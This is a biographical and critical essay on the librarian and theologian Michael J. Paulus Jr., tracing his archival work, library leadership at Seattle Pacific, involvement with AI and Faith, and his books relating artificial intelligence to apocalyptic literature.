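# Michael J. Paulus Jr.: librarian, theologian and writer on artificial intelligence

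## Seminary, library school and archives, 1989 to 2011

Michael J. Paulus Jr. is an American academic librarian with theological training who writes about artificial intelligence, libraries and Christian hope. As of December 2026, he is University Librarian at Creighton University, a Jesuit university with campuses in Omaha and Phoenix, and executive director of the university's new institute on technology. He ran the library of Seattle Pacific University, a Christian university in Washington State, from 2011 to 2024. Before that he was an archivist, and several ideas in his books on AI come from papers he wrote at that time.

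Paulus's first degree was in business administration, which he studied at the University of Washington from 1989 to 1993, according to *About Michael J. Paulus, Jr*, his page on bepress, a service that hosts scholars' publication lists. In 1999 he entered Princeton Theological Seminary, a Presbyterian graduate school in New Jersey, and he left in 2002 with a Master of Divinity in biblical studies. He went straight to Rutgers University for a Master of Library and Information Science, which he finished in 2004.

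The Master of Divinity, which normally takes three years, is the usual degree for people who mean to become Protestant ministers in the United States. Students read the Bible, doctrine and church history, and practise preaching and pastoral care, though some graduates go into teaching or, like Paulus, into other work. The library degree is close to a professional licence, since most American academic libraries expect their librarians to have it. Students learn to choose, describe and organise collections so that others can find things in them, and by 2002 a good deal of that work already involved databases and the web. Much later Paulus added a Doctor of Ministry (DMin), a professional doctorate in theology. Its students usually already have a career and return to study a problem that arises in it, whereas PhD students train for a career in research.

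### The Dead Sea Scrolls and the apocalypse

In *A Conversation in Faith with Michael Paulus*, a profile by the multi-faith AI ethics organisation AI and Faith, Paulus traces his interest in apocalyptic literature to his time on the seminary's Dead Sea Scrolls Project, while he was working towards his divinity degree. He later drew on the vocabulary of that literature in his writing on AI. The Princeton project edits and translates the scrolls, which are Jewish manuscripts, most of them more than two thousand years old, found in caves near Qumran, by the Dead Sea, from 1947 onwards.

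The word "apocalypse", which in ordinary English means a catastrophe, comes from the Greek for "uncovering". Scholars use it for a genre of ancient Jewish and Christian texts that claim to reveal a hidden reality. Typically, a human seer, often a revered figure from the distant past such as Enoch or Ezra, has visions or travels through heaven, and an angel explains what he sees. He learns what is really going on behind visible events and where history is heading, which is usually towards a judgement and a renewed world. In the book of Daniel, four beasts climb out of the sea, and Daniel learns that they stand for kingdoms whose power will end. Most historians date that vision to the 160s BC, when a foreign king was persecuting the Jews of Judea. The New Testament has one full example, the book of Revelation, also called the Apocalypse. The Qumran caves contained copies of Daniel and of parts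 of the book of Enoch, so someone studying the scrolls could easily become interested in the genre.

Paulus told AI and Faith that apocalyptic literature was the work of oppressed communities who refused to believe that the world as they found it was the world God had promised. He said they saw a greater power behind the empires, and a kingdom in which they could take part. This account is defensible but selective, since the texts also contain a great deal of slaughter, which many readers have taken as the main point. Paulus keeps his emphasis on hope in an essay on Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, which appears on Curator Magazine's *Michael Paulus* page. He tells readers to treat the novel like an apocalyptic text and to bring to it "an incredible hope for a beginning in an end."

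### A profession expecting its own end

Paulus became a librarian when many people were predicting the end of libraries. Two decades later, in *Interview with Author Michael Paulus on Hope in the Library* (Hays, 2026), he recalled "a lot of replacement narratives" in which the internet would replace libraries, digital resources would replace print, online services would replace talking to a librarian, and library buildings would survive as study halls without books. Library schools were turning into information schools. He accepted that the profession was changing, as it always had, but objected that too many people, including many in charge, stressed change "without enough continuity."

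He offered this recollection while explaining why he had written a book in defence of libraries, but the mood was real. EDUCAUSE Review's *Changing a Cultural Icon*, a 2006 essay on the academic library as a "virtual destination", treats Google's announcement of its book-scanning plans as a tipping point. By its account, nearly everyone then seemed to believe that the web would eventually hold everything, and academic libraries had already given up much of their fundamental role. The record of those years is more mixed than either side's story. Circulation at American academic libraries fell by about a fifth between 1998 and 2008, while their paper holdings grew by about a fifth.

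Paulus's first post, from 2004 to 2006, was technical services librarian for special collections at Princeton Theological Seminary, according to Creighton University's *Creighton names new University librarian*. Special collections are the rare books, manuscripts and personal papers that a library keeps apart from its open shelves, and technical services includes acquiring them, cataloguing them and getting them ready for use. In 2006 he moved to Whitman College, a liberal arts college in Walla Walla, Washington, where he was head of archives and special collections until 2011.

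One catalogue record can describe every copy of a printed novel, but a family's letters are unique and usually in no order that an outsider would understand. An archivist has to decide which papers to keep, work out how they relate to each other, box them, and write a guide to them. Until then, historians have no way of knowing that the letters are there, and archivists call such material a hidden collection. The Council on Library and Information Resources entry *Providing Access to Hidden Collections at Whitman College* lists Paulus as the contact for a project to make twenty of these collections accessible, a total of 242 linear feet of material dating from 1800 to 1970. They included the papers of the missionaries Henry and Eliza Spalding, the records of the valley's medical society, photographs of Northwest tribes, and the papers of a military tailor.

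He also had to put some of the archives online. Whitman set up an institutional repository called ARMINDA, a digital store where the college keeps and publishes its own material. It holds digitised items from the archives and other college collections, according to Whitman College's *Explore our Collections*. Paulus wrote about the plan in *Documentation in the Digital Age and the Whitman College Institutional Repository* (2008). In *Whitman College's Online Northwest Archives* (2009), a regional history blogger welcomed an early batch of material, including a handwritten journal by Lieutenant John Mullan and Marcus Whitman's missionary certificate. The blogger had met Paulus at a digital humanities gathering that autumn and called him a "forward-looking" archivist who understood "the new digital realm."

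### Books, blogs and one man's collection

Most of Paulus's early publications start from material in the collections around him. For *The Use and Abuse of Books* (2005), he edited and introduced an address that Archibald Alexander gave to new students at Princeton Seminary in the late 1820s. Alexander was the seminary's first professor and, until his death in 1851, its librarian. The C.S. Lewis Institute's *Archibald Alexander on The Use and Abuse of Books* counts thirty-four points in the manuscript, made up of twelve purposes that books can serve and twenty-two maxims for using them. Alexander calls books the scholar's armour and "the implements with which he performs his work." He says printing has made them so cheap and numerous that a student facing a full library may think it useless to begin. He advises students to find out which books on a subject are the best, read some of them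 repeatedly and talk about them with friends. He also warns them not to let reading take the place of thinking, because a mind can take in more than it can digest.

The argument is Alexander's, and Paulus, as editor, did not necessarily share it. Still, it was apt to publish in 2005. Alexander was a librarian whose students faced a flood of cheap print, and he proposed a set of habits for living with it. Paulus later extended the idea to libraries in general, telling Hays that they have come through technological change by developing "new human information practices to accompany technological information processes." He also kept working on the Princeton material. *Beyond 'Pabulum for the Undergraduates'* (2007) is his history of the seminary's library in the nineteenth century, which begins with a founding plan that called for "a complete theological library." In a 2011 article in the *Journal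 of the Early Republic*, he returned to Alexander and to the links between the new seminaries and the religious print culture that grew up with them.

Business letters he found at Princeton led him to another subject, the English writer and publisher Charles Williams. Creighton University's *Michael Paulus, MLIS, DMin* lists a 2009 book chapter on Williams's part in bringing Kierkegaard into English. It also lists "Blogging for the Record", a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Archival Organization* for which Paulus informally surveyed people at the seminary who kept blogs. He concluded that blogs are a new form of electronic record, lively but short-lived, that they have archival value, and that archivists should act early to preserve them.

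*Diaries, On-line Diaries, and the Future Loss to Archives* (2005) had already compared blogs with paper diaries and examined how they differ. The most important part of Paulus's conclusion is his advice to act early. A paper diary can lie in an attic for sixty years and still reach an archive in good condition, but a blog can vanish the day its author deletes it or the hosting company closes, so an archivist who waits for a bequest may get nothing. His informal survey at one seminary is weak evidence about blogs in general, but that hardly affects his argument, which rests on how the medium works.

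Myron Eells (1843–1907), a missionary and scholar born in the Pacific Northwest, collected books, papers and artefacts that were in danger of being separated. After his death they went to Whitman College, where they became important core collections of the library, the archives and the museum, as Paulus described in *Cultural Record Keepers* (2008). Paulus returned to the case to make a larger argument in *The Converging Histories and Futures of Libraries, Archives, and Museums* (2011).

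Paulus begins with the origins of the words. An archive was once an office building, "library" came from a term for writing material, and a museum was a place for worshipping the Muses. The modern division of labour among the three institutions was only taking shape when Eells was collecting. In the twentieth century librarians, archivists and curators each developed their own professional practices, and Eells's collection was divided by type of material as a result. If, for example, Eells had bought a basket, recorded the purchase in a notebook, and written a comment about such baskets in the margin of a printed book, the three items would now be in three departments, each with its own system of description. A researcher who found one would have no particular reason to look for the others. Paulus suggests that digital tools could reunite such a collection and make it easier to discover,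 interpret and use.

The profession was debating how far that could go. *Libraries, Archives, and Museums in the Twenty-First Century*, an article on the same convergence, examines to what extent common goals imply common means. There is a good case for caution, since a curator records things about a basket that a library catalogue has no field for, and linking two databases does not bring the basket and the notebook physically together. Paulus presents his ideas about reunification as preliminary. The historical half of his article is stronger, because if the divisions between the three professions are about a century old, they are not inevitable.

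### The archival cycle and the library as a technology

"Reconceptualizing Academic Libraries and Archives in the Digital Age", which the journal *portal* published in 2011, is the most general of the early papers. Paulus had taken up the theme in a 2010 talk to the Whitman faculty, *The Archive in the 21st Century*. The paper combines two standard models of a document's life cycle, and in both of them the person responsible for keeping the document becomes involved late. In the model for books, an author writes a book, a publisher issues it, a library buys it and people read it. In the model for records, an office creates a record, uses it, files it, and eventually destroys it or hands it to an archive.

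Paulus merges the two into what he calls the archival cycle, which runs from creation through distribution, reception and storage to preservation, and starts again when people make new work from what has been kept. Someone has to plan for the preservation of digital material when it is made or published, because a web journal has no printed copies spread across hundreds of libraries to protect it from accident. Librarians and archivists therefore take on work at new stages of the cycle, and their jobs become more alike. A college repository like Whitman's is a small example, since the same staff can publish a document and preserve it. The model doesn't show how staff would find time for the added work. An archivist who advises professors on their files still has a couple of hundred feet of unprocessed paper to deal with.

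Other archivists had similar ideas. In *Janus in Cyberspace*, his presidential address to the Society of American Archivists, Pearce-Moses (2006) took the two-faced Roman god as the profession's patron and urged his colleagues to look mainly forward, since they preserve the past for the sake of the future. Paulus's own contribution was to draw on much older precedents. By 2007 he was arguing that a library that digitises old books and builds a repository for new work is not doing something entirely new, because the ancient libraries at Nineveh, Qumran and Caesarea had also collected, interpreted, produced and distributed texts in one place. On this view, the "bookless" library and the library as a warehouse of books are both recent and rather narrow ideas of what a library is for.

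In April 2011, during his last months at Whitman, Paulus drew openly on both his seminary and library training in a talk to regional archivists called *The Apocalypse of the Book* (2011). He told them that everyone had heard about the end of the book, and he played on the words "end" and "apocalypse." Old books, he said, still have ends, meaning purposes, and still hold apocalypses, meaning things to uncover.

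Paulus took the same material to Seattle. *Becoming a People of the Library*, a later talk there, calls the library the church's "Technology for Texts, Transmission, and Transformation." His slides define a library partly as a selected collection that someone mediates for a community. They run from Alexandria, Qumran and Caesarea through the theological library at Princeton to the internet and a Bible app. If a library is itself a technology, and one of the oldest still in use, then a librarian who takes up a new machine is still doing a librarian's work. Paulus had formed this argument several years before he applied it to AI.

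## Library dean at Seattle Pacific University and the first ties to AI and Faith, 2011 to 2019

Members of the Free Methodist Church, a Protestant denomination, founded Seattle Pacific in 1891. Paulus arrived as University Librarian in July 2011, and his title later changed to Dean of the Library. From 2016 he was also assistant provost for educational technology, responsible for the staff who helped professors with online teaching and media. In 2018 the library launched a minor in information studies, which he directed. His writing on technology and faith grew out of this work, particularly out of a help desk on the library's lower level.

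### A library that lent fewer books

In the summer of 2011 the library turned that floor from a storage area into a place to work. Paulus reported in *Friends of the Library Newsletter Autumn 2011* that staff had cut back the space for printed journals and made room for the university archives and the Tech Desk, where students could use new equipment and learn how it worked. *The New Academic Library*, Overstreet's article for the university's magazine, describes two students editing a film there while a student worker at the Tech Desk teaches another student to animate her slides.

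Paulus put the archives and the Tech Desk together so that people could study original documents, read the journals and make something new on one floor. He wrote that the floor therefore represented "the process of scholarly communication," an idea close to the archival cycle he published the same year.

The table shows how people used the library, starting with the year before Paulus came. The figures for later years are from his *SPU Library Annual Report 2013-2014*, *Friends of the Library Newsletter Autumn 2016* and *SPU Library Annual Report 2017-2018*.

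| | 2010–11 | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the library | 243,425 | 264,811 | 255,777 | 215,595 |
| Books lent | 54,109 | 44,196 | 37,427 | 24,154 |
| Classes taught by librarians | 180 | 224 | 194 | 229 |

Book loans fell by more than half. According to the reports, students borrowed about eleven books each in 2013–14 and seven in 2017–18, which implies that enrollment fell from roughly 4,000 to 3,500. The enrollment decline accounts for only a small part of the fall in loans. E-books made up some of the difference, with 19,258 checked out in 2017–18, but full-text downloads were slightly lower than four years earlier.

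In the 2016 newsletter, Paulus argued that if libraries only gave people access to information, the internet would largely replace them. Their real work, he said, is to select material and help people use it well. The figures partly support him. Librarians taught about a quarter more classes in 2017–18 than in the year before he arrived, but fewer people visited the library. Loans of laptops, cameras and other equipment also fell, from 6,275 in 2013–14 to 5,384.

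Some of the other changes continued work he had begun at Whitman. In 2013–14 the library launched a repository, Digital Commons, with just over 200 documents by the university's scholars, and the collection grew to about 3,500 in four years. The library also moved to a catalogue system shared by members of the Orbis Cascade Alliance, a consortium of colleges in the Pacific Northwest. It opened for fourteen more hours a week. By 2017–18 the educational technology staff held more than 140 consultations a year with professors.

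The information studies minor was a bigger departure, because libraries rarely run their own academic programmes. Seattle Pacific University Library announced it as a response to the need for "more reflective, critical, and ethical engagement" with information technology. Three students graduated with the minor in 2019. According to Seattle Pacific University's *Our First Information Studies Graduates!*, they had helped the City of Seattle review grant applications, and the city gave $320,000 to organisations working on the "digital divide", the gap between people with and without good access to technology.

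### From a survey to digital wisdom

In early 2014 the library surveyed undergraduates about technology, partly to find out whether the Tech Desk was useful. Students valued the equipment, the training and the space. Paulus and Ryan Ingersoll, the library's head of technology, were more struck that students wanted and needed help thinking about the role of technology in their spiritual lives, a finding they reported in *Digital Wisdom for a Digital Age* (2014).

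They also thought the survey was evidence against the idea of "digital natives", a term popularised by the education consultant Marc Prensky for people who grew up with computers and supposedly handle them by instinct. In *The Beginning of Digital Wisdom*, Paulus and Ingersoll (2015) argued that many of these people are "digital naïves", because someone can be used to a device without being good at using it. They cited research in which new students reported declining confidence in their computer skills, employers found graduates' technical skills wanting, and young people's moral reasoning went little further than protecting themselves.

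The survey is weak support for such a broad claim. One might expect students at a Christian university to connect technology with their faith, and a survey about a library service is likely to attract people who use it. The wider research is better evidence that young people are less capable online than older people assume.

Prensky had moved on to "digital wisdom", by which he meant using digital tools wisely and becoming wiser through them. Paulus adopted the phrase and added theological content, which Prensky's version lacked. In the 2013–14 annual report, digital wisdom is still only one of the plans for the Tech Desk. By that September, he and Ingersoll had a working definition that linked attention, analysis and action. A student might notice, for example, that she checks her phone every few minutes while reading, work out which app is prompting her, and turn off its notifications.

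In November 2015 the library brought in three theologians for public lectures on the subject, which Paulus announced in his *Friends of the Library Newsletter Autumn 2015*. Jana Bennett of the University of Dayton spoke on identity and social media, Brent Waters of Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary on living faithfully in a technological culture, and Michael Burdett of Oxford on Christian practice and the internet. The visitors also met Paulus and two colleagues, Bruce Baker, who taught business ethics, and Michael Langford, who taught theology. On the more practical side of the programme, library and educational technology staff were using a framework to plan their services and teaching, which Paulus (2017) presented at a conference in Spokane in *From Digital Literacy to Digital Wisdom*.

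Paulus, Baker and Langford started a blog called Digital Wisdom in early 2018 on Patheos, a website that hosts writing on religion. Their opening post, *The Beginning of Digital Wisdom* (2018), has the same title as the 2015 paper but applies the paper's diagnosis to everybody, not just students. They wrote that people use tools whose algorithms are company secrets, that the old ways of deciding what to trust are failing, and that hardly anyone raises ethical questions when designing or adopting technology. They thought the Christian tradition could help because of its long history of thought about wisdom.

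Paulus drafted about nine theses on technology in 2017, the five hundredth anniversary of Martin Luther's ninety-five. He used them in his courses and posted a revised set on the blog on the last day of 2019. In *9.5 Theses about Technology*, Paulus (2019) wrote that technology has been part of human life from the beginning, that it is neither inevitable nor neutral, and that managing attention is the greatest challenge people now face. In the ninth thesis, he finds cause for hope but calls for stories about the future that are "truly apocalyptic" and go beyond both utopia and dystopia, an idea he later developed in a book.

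The remaining half-thesis is that innovation needs to be balanced with curation and that human creation needs limits. Paulus counts it as a half because he finds the right balance and limits ambiguous. This is candid, but an engineer or a legislator would most want to know what that balance and those limits are.

### The framework of 2019

Paulus, Baker and Langford set out their approach at length in "A Framework for Digital Wisdom in Higher Education", which *Christian Scholar's Review* published in 2019. They begin with a precedent from the scholar Chad Wellmon. When German critics complained of a "plague of books", reformers responded by creating the modern research university, with methods of teaching and scholarship that trained people to cope with print. They call such methods "formative technologies". Archibald Alexander's maxims for students facing a full library, which Paulus had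 edited in 2005, would be an early American example. Paulus and his coauthors say that colleges are hastily updating their equipment when their formative practices need updating more.

The first part of the framework is a set of theological principles about the purpose, or *telos* in Greek, of human life. The authors find technology in both the first and last books of the Bible. In Genesis, God gives the first human a garden to cultivate before there is any sin, so toolmaking is not a result of sin, although the tower of Babel soon shows how sinful people can misuse it. Revelation ends with a city that has a garden at its centre, and the rulers of the world bring into it the best of what people have made. The authors presume that this includes technology. They conclude that Christians should judge a tool by whether it serves the new creation, their term for the present world as God is transforming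 it. The biblical text mentions no machines, so a reader who doubts the presumption will also question how much of today's technology belongs in that city.

The second part is cultural critique, which the authors call "cultural exegesis" and which means reading a culture as closely as a scholar reads scripture. They organise it around Immanuel Kant's three questions of what people can know, what they may hope and what they should do. One example under the last question is a study, published in 2014, in which Facebook altered users' moods by showing them more positive or more negative posts. The authors object that the study disregarded users' freedom to choose and took some of it away, an objection that holds even if the changes in mood were slight.

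On the question of knowledge, they argue that a library is a better technology than the internet for getting information because it depends on people who help others learn what to pay attention to. The library's own figures complicate this argument. In 2017–18 it logged more than two million searches of its electronic resources, compared with about 5,600 reference questions and research consultations. Librarians had chosen those resources and taught some 4,200 students in classes, but most of the searches must have happened with no librarian involved.

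The third part consists of proposed practices for forming character: meditation and fasting for attention, Sabbath and worship for identity, and solitude and silence for agency, meaning the ability to act on one's own intentions. Fasting here means giving up something good for a while to remember what matters more. A student might do without news alerts while studying, or take notes on paper, and then go back to the device with a clearer idea of what it is for.

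The framework is partly a reply to the Christian writer Andy Crouch, who had argued that digital technologies do almost nothing to form human beings and are at best neutral. The three authors want a more constructive approach, in which people learn to use the technology well and even pray with it. They mention meditation apps and suggest podcasts for reflection in class. Yet several of their six practices work mainly by getting people to put the device down, which supports much of Crouch's argument. They recommend trying the practices but do not test them on students, so how well they work remains an open question.

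### Faith Perspectives on AI

While the blog was getting under way, Baker was also helping to set up a new group in Seattle. AI and Faith's *Announcing the Formation of "Faith Perspectives on AI"*, which dates from late 2017 or soon after, introduced a consortium of seven organisations:

- the Muslim Association of Puget Sound
- Temple De Hirsch Sinai, a Jewish congregation
- University Presbyterian Church
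- Union Church
- Seattle Pacific's School of Business and Economics
- TheoTech, a Christian technology venture
- the comparative religion programme at the University of Washington

The founders had noticed that religious people were largely missing from the debate on AI ethics. Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM had recently created the Partnership on AI, an industry body. Of the twenty partners that had since joined, only an ethics centre at the Jesuit-run Santa Clara University showed any religious orientation. The founders also quoted the historian Yuval Harari, who had written that the scriptures contain nothing about artificial intelligence and that most clergy do not understand the latest science. They answered that hundreds and perhaps thousands of skilled technology workers around Seattle were religious, and that these workers and their congregations could contribute technical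 knowledge and moral tradition.

That is a good reply to Harari's remark about clergy but a weaker one to his remark about scripture, since a devout engineer at Microsoft may understand machine learning well and still find no guidance on it in the Bible or the Quran. The founders answered that religions have thought about the value of human life for thousands of years and had recently applied that thinking to biotechnology.

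The announcement lists Baker and David Brenner, who later chaired the board, as contacts but does not name Paulus. The group first met in January 2018 and became a nonprofit under the name AI and Faith. According to his AI and Faith profile, *Michael J. Paulus*, he joined that April and is now an advisor. AI and Faith's *Reflections on 2018 and a Look Ahead to 2019* nevertheless counts him among the 26 "Founding Experts" the group had at the end of its first year.

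AI and Faith used the title "Founding Expert" broadly, also giving it to a retired navy chaplain, a Microsoft manager and three others when it began recruiting elsewhere in the country. A 2019 speaker's note, Christian Transhumanism's *Michael Paulus of AI & Faith to speak at Christian Transhumanist Conference*, calls Paulus a "founding member", which is fair if it means that he belonged to the first group of experts, but Baker and Brenner have a better claim to having started the organisation.

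### The unconference of December 2018

Paulus's most visible contribution in that first year was an unconference at his library on 8 December 2018, co-hosted by Seattle Pacific, AI and Faith and TheoTech. Seattle Pacific University's *technology faith unconference* lists four planners: Paulus, Brenner, Chris Lim of TheoTech and Daniel Rasmus of the firm Serious Insights. An unconference has no set programme or formal talks. Participants agree on topics at the start of the day, and everyone is expected to join in.

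They held twelve discussions in three rooms, and ten of the groups handed in notes, which the Seattle Pacific University Library published as *Technology and Faith Unconference Notes* (2018). The first group talked about a church with 16,000 members inside Roblox, an online platform where people build and play games. The organiser typed sermons into the chat and held two services, both to suit different time zones and to stop the server from crashing. The group wondered whether this was real worship, and whether people can be fully themselves when nobody knows their age or race. Someone brought up Judaism, which had to reinvent its religious life after the destruction of the Temple. Another comment was that in Buddhism the question might be whether the teacher and the teaching are authentic.

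Other groups discussed questions that also came up at secular AI conferences. One weighed the prediction that automation would eliminate low-wage jobs in poor countries against the hope that it would create new kinds of work. A group on bias asked who decides which biases to remove from a system's training data. Another discussed robot companions for lonely old people and whether an inferior relationship is better than none. In a session on evaluating technology, someone recalled that Boeing asked in its project reviews what a successful project would do for the company, and suggested also asking what the project might do to the company.

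The discussion of what it means to be human ranged from octopuses to the Trinity. Participants also considered whether they would invite their AI to church, and one answered, "Well why not?"

The group on faith and AI ethics had the hardest job, because it asked what a religious perspective adds. Suggestions included the golden rule, the soul, a universe with a purpose, and the long history of religious support for human rights. But the notes also include the suggestion that believers may bring only different motives to the same work, and that this "might just be all there is." If so, the case for including religious people in the debate is mostly about representation, since so many of the people AI affects are religious. That claim is easier to defend than the one the founding announcement made for their ethical traditions, but it is also weaker.

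The notes seldom identify a speaker, so it is unclear from them what Paulus said. In one line that anticipates his later work, a group on critical thinking asked how people could work in partnership with "automated agency" without letting it shape them. Artificial agency, the capacity of automated systems to act on information and affect the world, became a central term in his 2023 book.

The technology news site GeekWire reported on the day under a headline about God and Alexa. The article opens with the question of whether a computer could become God. In that opening, which AI and Faith reposted, Lim says that AI could fit the book of Revelation's prophecies "hand-in-glove", though he was not convinced of a connection. At least one participant had compared AI to the Antichrist. This is a minor theme in the notes, and it belongs to the catastrophic reading of the Apocalypse that Paulus has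 spent much of his career arguing against.

Paulus stayed connected with AI and Faith while running a separate faculty research group on AI at his university. Westside Presbyterian Church's *Getting Our (Biblical) Story Straight on AI and Christian Discipleship* (2024) advertised a class on AI that Brenner led for a local congregation in April 2024, with Paulus as the guest for the session on "Death, Apocalypse and AI". It compared the Bible's story of creation, fall, redemption and restoration with the futures that technology companies and transhumanists describe. AI and Faith had 165 members by then.

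## The research group, the doctorate and two books on AI, 2017 to 2024

Paulus spoke about technology and the apocalypse before he wrote much about AI. In September 2015 he gave a talk called *Our Technological Past and Future*, about the technological hopes and fears in apocalyptic literature. He gave it at Samford University, in Alabama, at a conference on the church and transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.

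Two years later he began a DMin at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, with an emphasis on science and technology. He graduated in 2021 with a final project called "Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination: Exploring Narratives about AI, Faith, and the Future". His next two books took their titles from it. Most of his ten fellow graduates wrote about congregational life, including worship during lockdown and fixed hours of prayer.

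Paulus had run the library at Seattle Pacific for about six years when he started his doctorate, and for about ten when he finished it. Readers of the AI and Faith profile could easily get this order wrong, because it mentions his library degree and "a doctorate in technology and theology", then says this explains how he came to join Seattle Pacific in 2011.

### Seven professors and a collection of essays

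While he was working on the DMin, Paulus organised a year-long faculty research group on AI and Christian faith. The website Explore AI Ethics (2019) carried the university's story about it that November. Two of the members, Bruce Baker and Michael Langford, had already written the digital wisdom framework with him. The others, according to Seattle Pacific University's *A functional faith*, were the philosopher Rebekah Rice, the psychologist Phil Baker, the computer scientist Carlos Arias and David Wicks, who taught education.

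Rice wondered whether people might one day build something they "couldn't ethically turn off". Arias thought people would inevitably use AI for both good and bad, and said the group had an advantage in being close to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He also said that every member was a committed Christian. That made it easier to write theology together, but it left nobody in the group to argue that theology adds nothing to AI ethics, a possibility someone had raised at the 2018 unconference.

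Paulus and Langford (2022) edited the group's essays into a book, *AI, Faith, and the Future*, which came out in June 2022. In the first part, Arias explains the technology, Rice asks what is artificial and what is intelligent about it, and Langford sets out a theological framework. The second part covers personhood, behaviour, education, work, and sin and grace. Bruce Baker ends the book with a litany, a prayer that a leader and congregation say in turn.

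Paulus's own chapter, *Automation and Apocalypse* (2022), compares three visions of the future of work. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, machines have taken nearly all the meaningful jobs and most people feel useless. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of work and argues that people could find meaning elsewhere. In Paulus's reading, Vonnegut shows why work matters but doubts that people can save it, while Danaher shows what a world without work would lose. Paulus finds the third vision at the end of Revelation, where human work, and perhaps automation, helps transform the world. In an earlier post on Patheos, he had drawn on the theologian Miroslav Volf, who explains work by the future God has promised rather than by its evolutionary past.

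The comparison is uneven because a reader can check Danaher's premises and reject one, while the vision in Revelation convinces mainly people who already trust its source.

Paulus told AI and Faith that people can respond to a technology in three ways. They can refuse it, as when someone quits a social media platform, or use it grudgingly, as when someone stays to keep in touch with friends. He prefers the third, "proactive design", which means admitting the harm a technology does and working to make it serve people better. This is good advice for an engineer at Amazon or a university committee choosing software, but an ordinary user has little to design.

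### The lecture that became a book

On 12 April 2022 Paulus gave the Winifred E. Weter Lecture, an honour that Seattle Pacific awards for faculty scholarship. In a post announcing it, *Lecture on AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, he said the lecture was part of a larger book project that he was "just finishing up". Cascade Books published the book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, in May 2023. The bookseller Readings lists it at 162 pages. Four of the six chapters in its table of contents follow the lecture. Paulus added one on technological apocalypses, the subject of his 2015 talk, and one on "our information apocalypse".

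The theologian Elaine Graham (2023) reviewed the book in *Theology*. Jack Esselink (2024) reviewed the earlier collection, *AI, Faith, and the Future*, in the *Journal of Reformed Theology*.

In the lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination* (2022), Paulus uses "AI" for any "automated data processing by computational artifacts". He concedes that people dispute the term, and that it could be defined to include even a calculator or only machines that match a human mind. His definition lets him discuss a robot vacuum cleaner, a factory control system and Amazon's hiring software together, and connect them to a long history of human tools.

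Paulus's definition, however, hides differences that matter for safety. If a payroll program underpays someone, a programmer can find the faulty rule and change it. A large language model learns its behaviour in training, and its developers often cannot tell which part of it produced a given answer. Both count as AI under his definition, but a reassuring argument about the payroll program may not hold for the language model. The differences have also grown since 2022, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

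### Four information revolutions

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that information technology is changing how people see themselves, as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did. Paulus takes up this idea of an information revolution and finds three earlier ones.

The first revolution gave people **attention**. Between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* began to leave behind art and complex weapons. Paulus sees these as evidence that people could now think about information instead of just reacting to it, and so could plan, tell stories and imagine a different world. The historian Yuval Harari calls this change the "Tree of Knowledge mutation". Paulus pairs it with the story of Eden, in which the first humans gain knowledge and then need wisdom to use it.

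The second produced information **agencies**, his term for institutions such as courts, markets and temples. They arose in the cities that followed the invention of farming some 12,000 years ago. By pooling the efforts of many people, they allowed a city to pursue goals that no individual could reach and to outlast its founders. Paulus calls such cities "semi-autonomous systems". His biblical example is Babel, whose builders want to make a name for themselves and rely on nobody else.

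Information **artifacts** appeared about 5,000 years ago, when officials in those cities began to write things down. By the second millennium BC there were libraries, which selected texts and helped people use them. Apocalypses also belong to this revolution, since scribes wrote them and filled them with references to scrolls.

The current revolution is automation. Since the 1940s, electronic computers have been able to process information without a person attending to each step. Paulus dates AI's arrival in everyday life to 2011, when Apple introduced Siri.

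He fears that automation could undo the earlier gains. Drawing on the writer James Williams, he describes three levels of distraction. A phone alert might interrupt a student who is reading. After a year of alerts, she may find that she has not become the reader she wanted to be. Eventually she may lose some of her ability to reflect, and with it her ability to decide what she wants.

A historian might object that a period of up to 140,000 years is too long to call a revolution, and that there is little evidence of what early humans were thinking. But Paulus's warning depends only on the more modest claim that people had to acquire these abilities and can lose them again.

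### The quarrel with Ellul

Paulus next discusses a conference on AI, robotics and space that Amazon held in Las Vegas in 2019. Jeff Bezos had announced it by declaring the beginning of "a golden age of AI". During the pandemic the following year, Amazon nearly doubled its human workforce to do work its robots could not. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Paulus cites, Amazon's automated personnel systems fired some people by accident.

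In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul argued that modern people apply the most efficient method to every part of life, and that the resulting system now runs by its own logic. He compared a human being to a token that starts a slot machine and then has no further part in its operation. In a companion book, *The Meaning of the City*, he traced the problem to Cain, who murders his brother and then builds the Bible's first city. Ellul saw the city as an act of rebellion that no one could reform. He believed God would replace it at the end of time, and that nothing people had made would carry over into the new one.

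Paulus accepts most of the diagnosis and thinks AI has made it more apt, but he rejects the conclusion. Revelation contrasts two cities, Babylon and New Jerusalem. John, its author, uses Babylon to mean Rome, which grew rich by exploiting workers, kept the peace by killing and enslaving people, and believed it would last for ever. When Babylon falls, its music stops and its craftsmen and millers disappear. Paulus sees the music and the work as good things caught up in a bad system, and thinks they will need a new city. He finds that city in New Jerusalem, to which the nations bring their glory.

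He also argues that the two cities exist together, rather than one simply following the other. John mentions New Jerusalem coming down long before he describes it, and an angel announces Babylon's fall before it happens. Following the biblical scholar David deSilva, Paulus concludes that John shows his readers two ways of organising human life. Both were already present in the seven cities of Asia Minor that John addressed, and Paulus thinks both have been present in every city since. A modern city might, for example, have a warehouse where software sets a punishing pace and a clinic where similar software detects illnesses early.

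Technologies that serve Babylon will therefore perish with it, while others may find a lasting place in New Jerusalem. Paulus says these could include autonomous artificial agents. In a 2024 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope*, he supports this claim by citing Hugh of St Victor, a twelfth-century theologian who distinguished the works of God, nature and the human maker. People make new things from what already exists, and often spoil what God has made. Hugh believed that Christ's work transforms both natural and human works, so that human tools have a part in the new creation. Paulus extends this to AI, provided it is connected to "the work of a greater agent".

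Both men can find some support in Revelation. Ellul can point out that the first earth passes away and that New Jerusalem comes down from God rather than being built on earth. Paulus can cite the treasures of the nations, which are brought into the city, and Christ's statement that he is making all things new, which some commentators read as describing something already under way. Even if Paulus is right, the text doesn't mention machines, which was already a problem for the 2019 framework.

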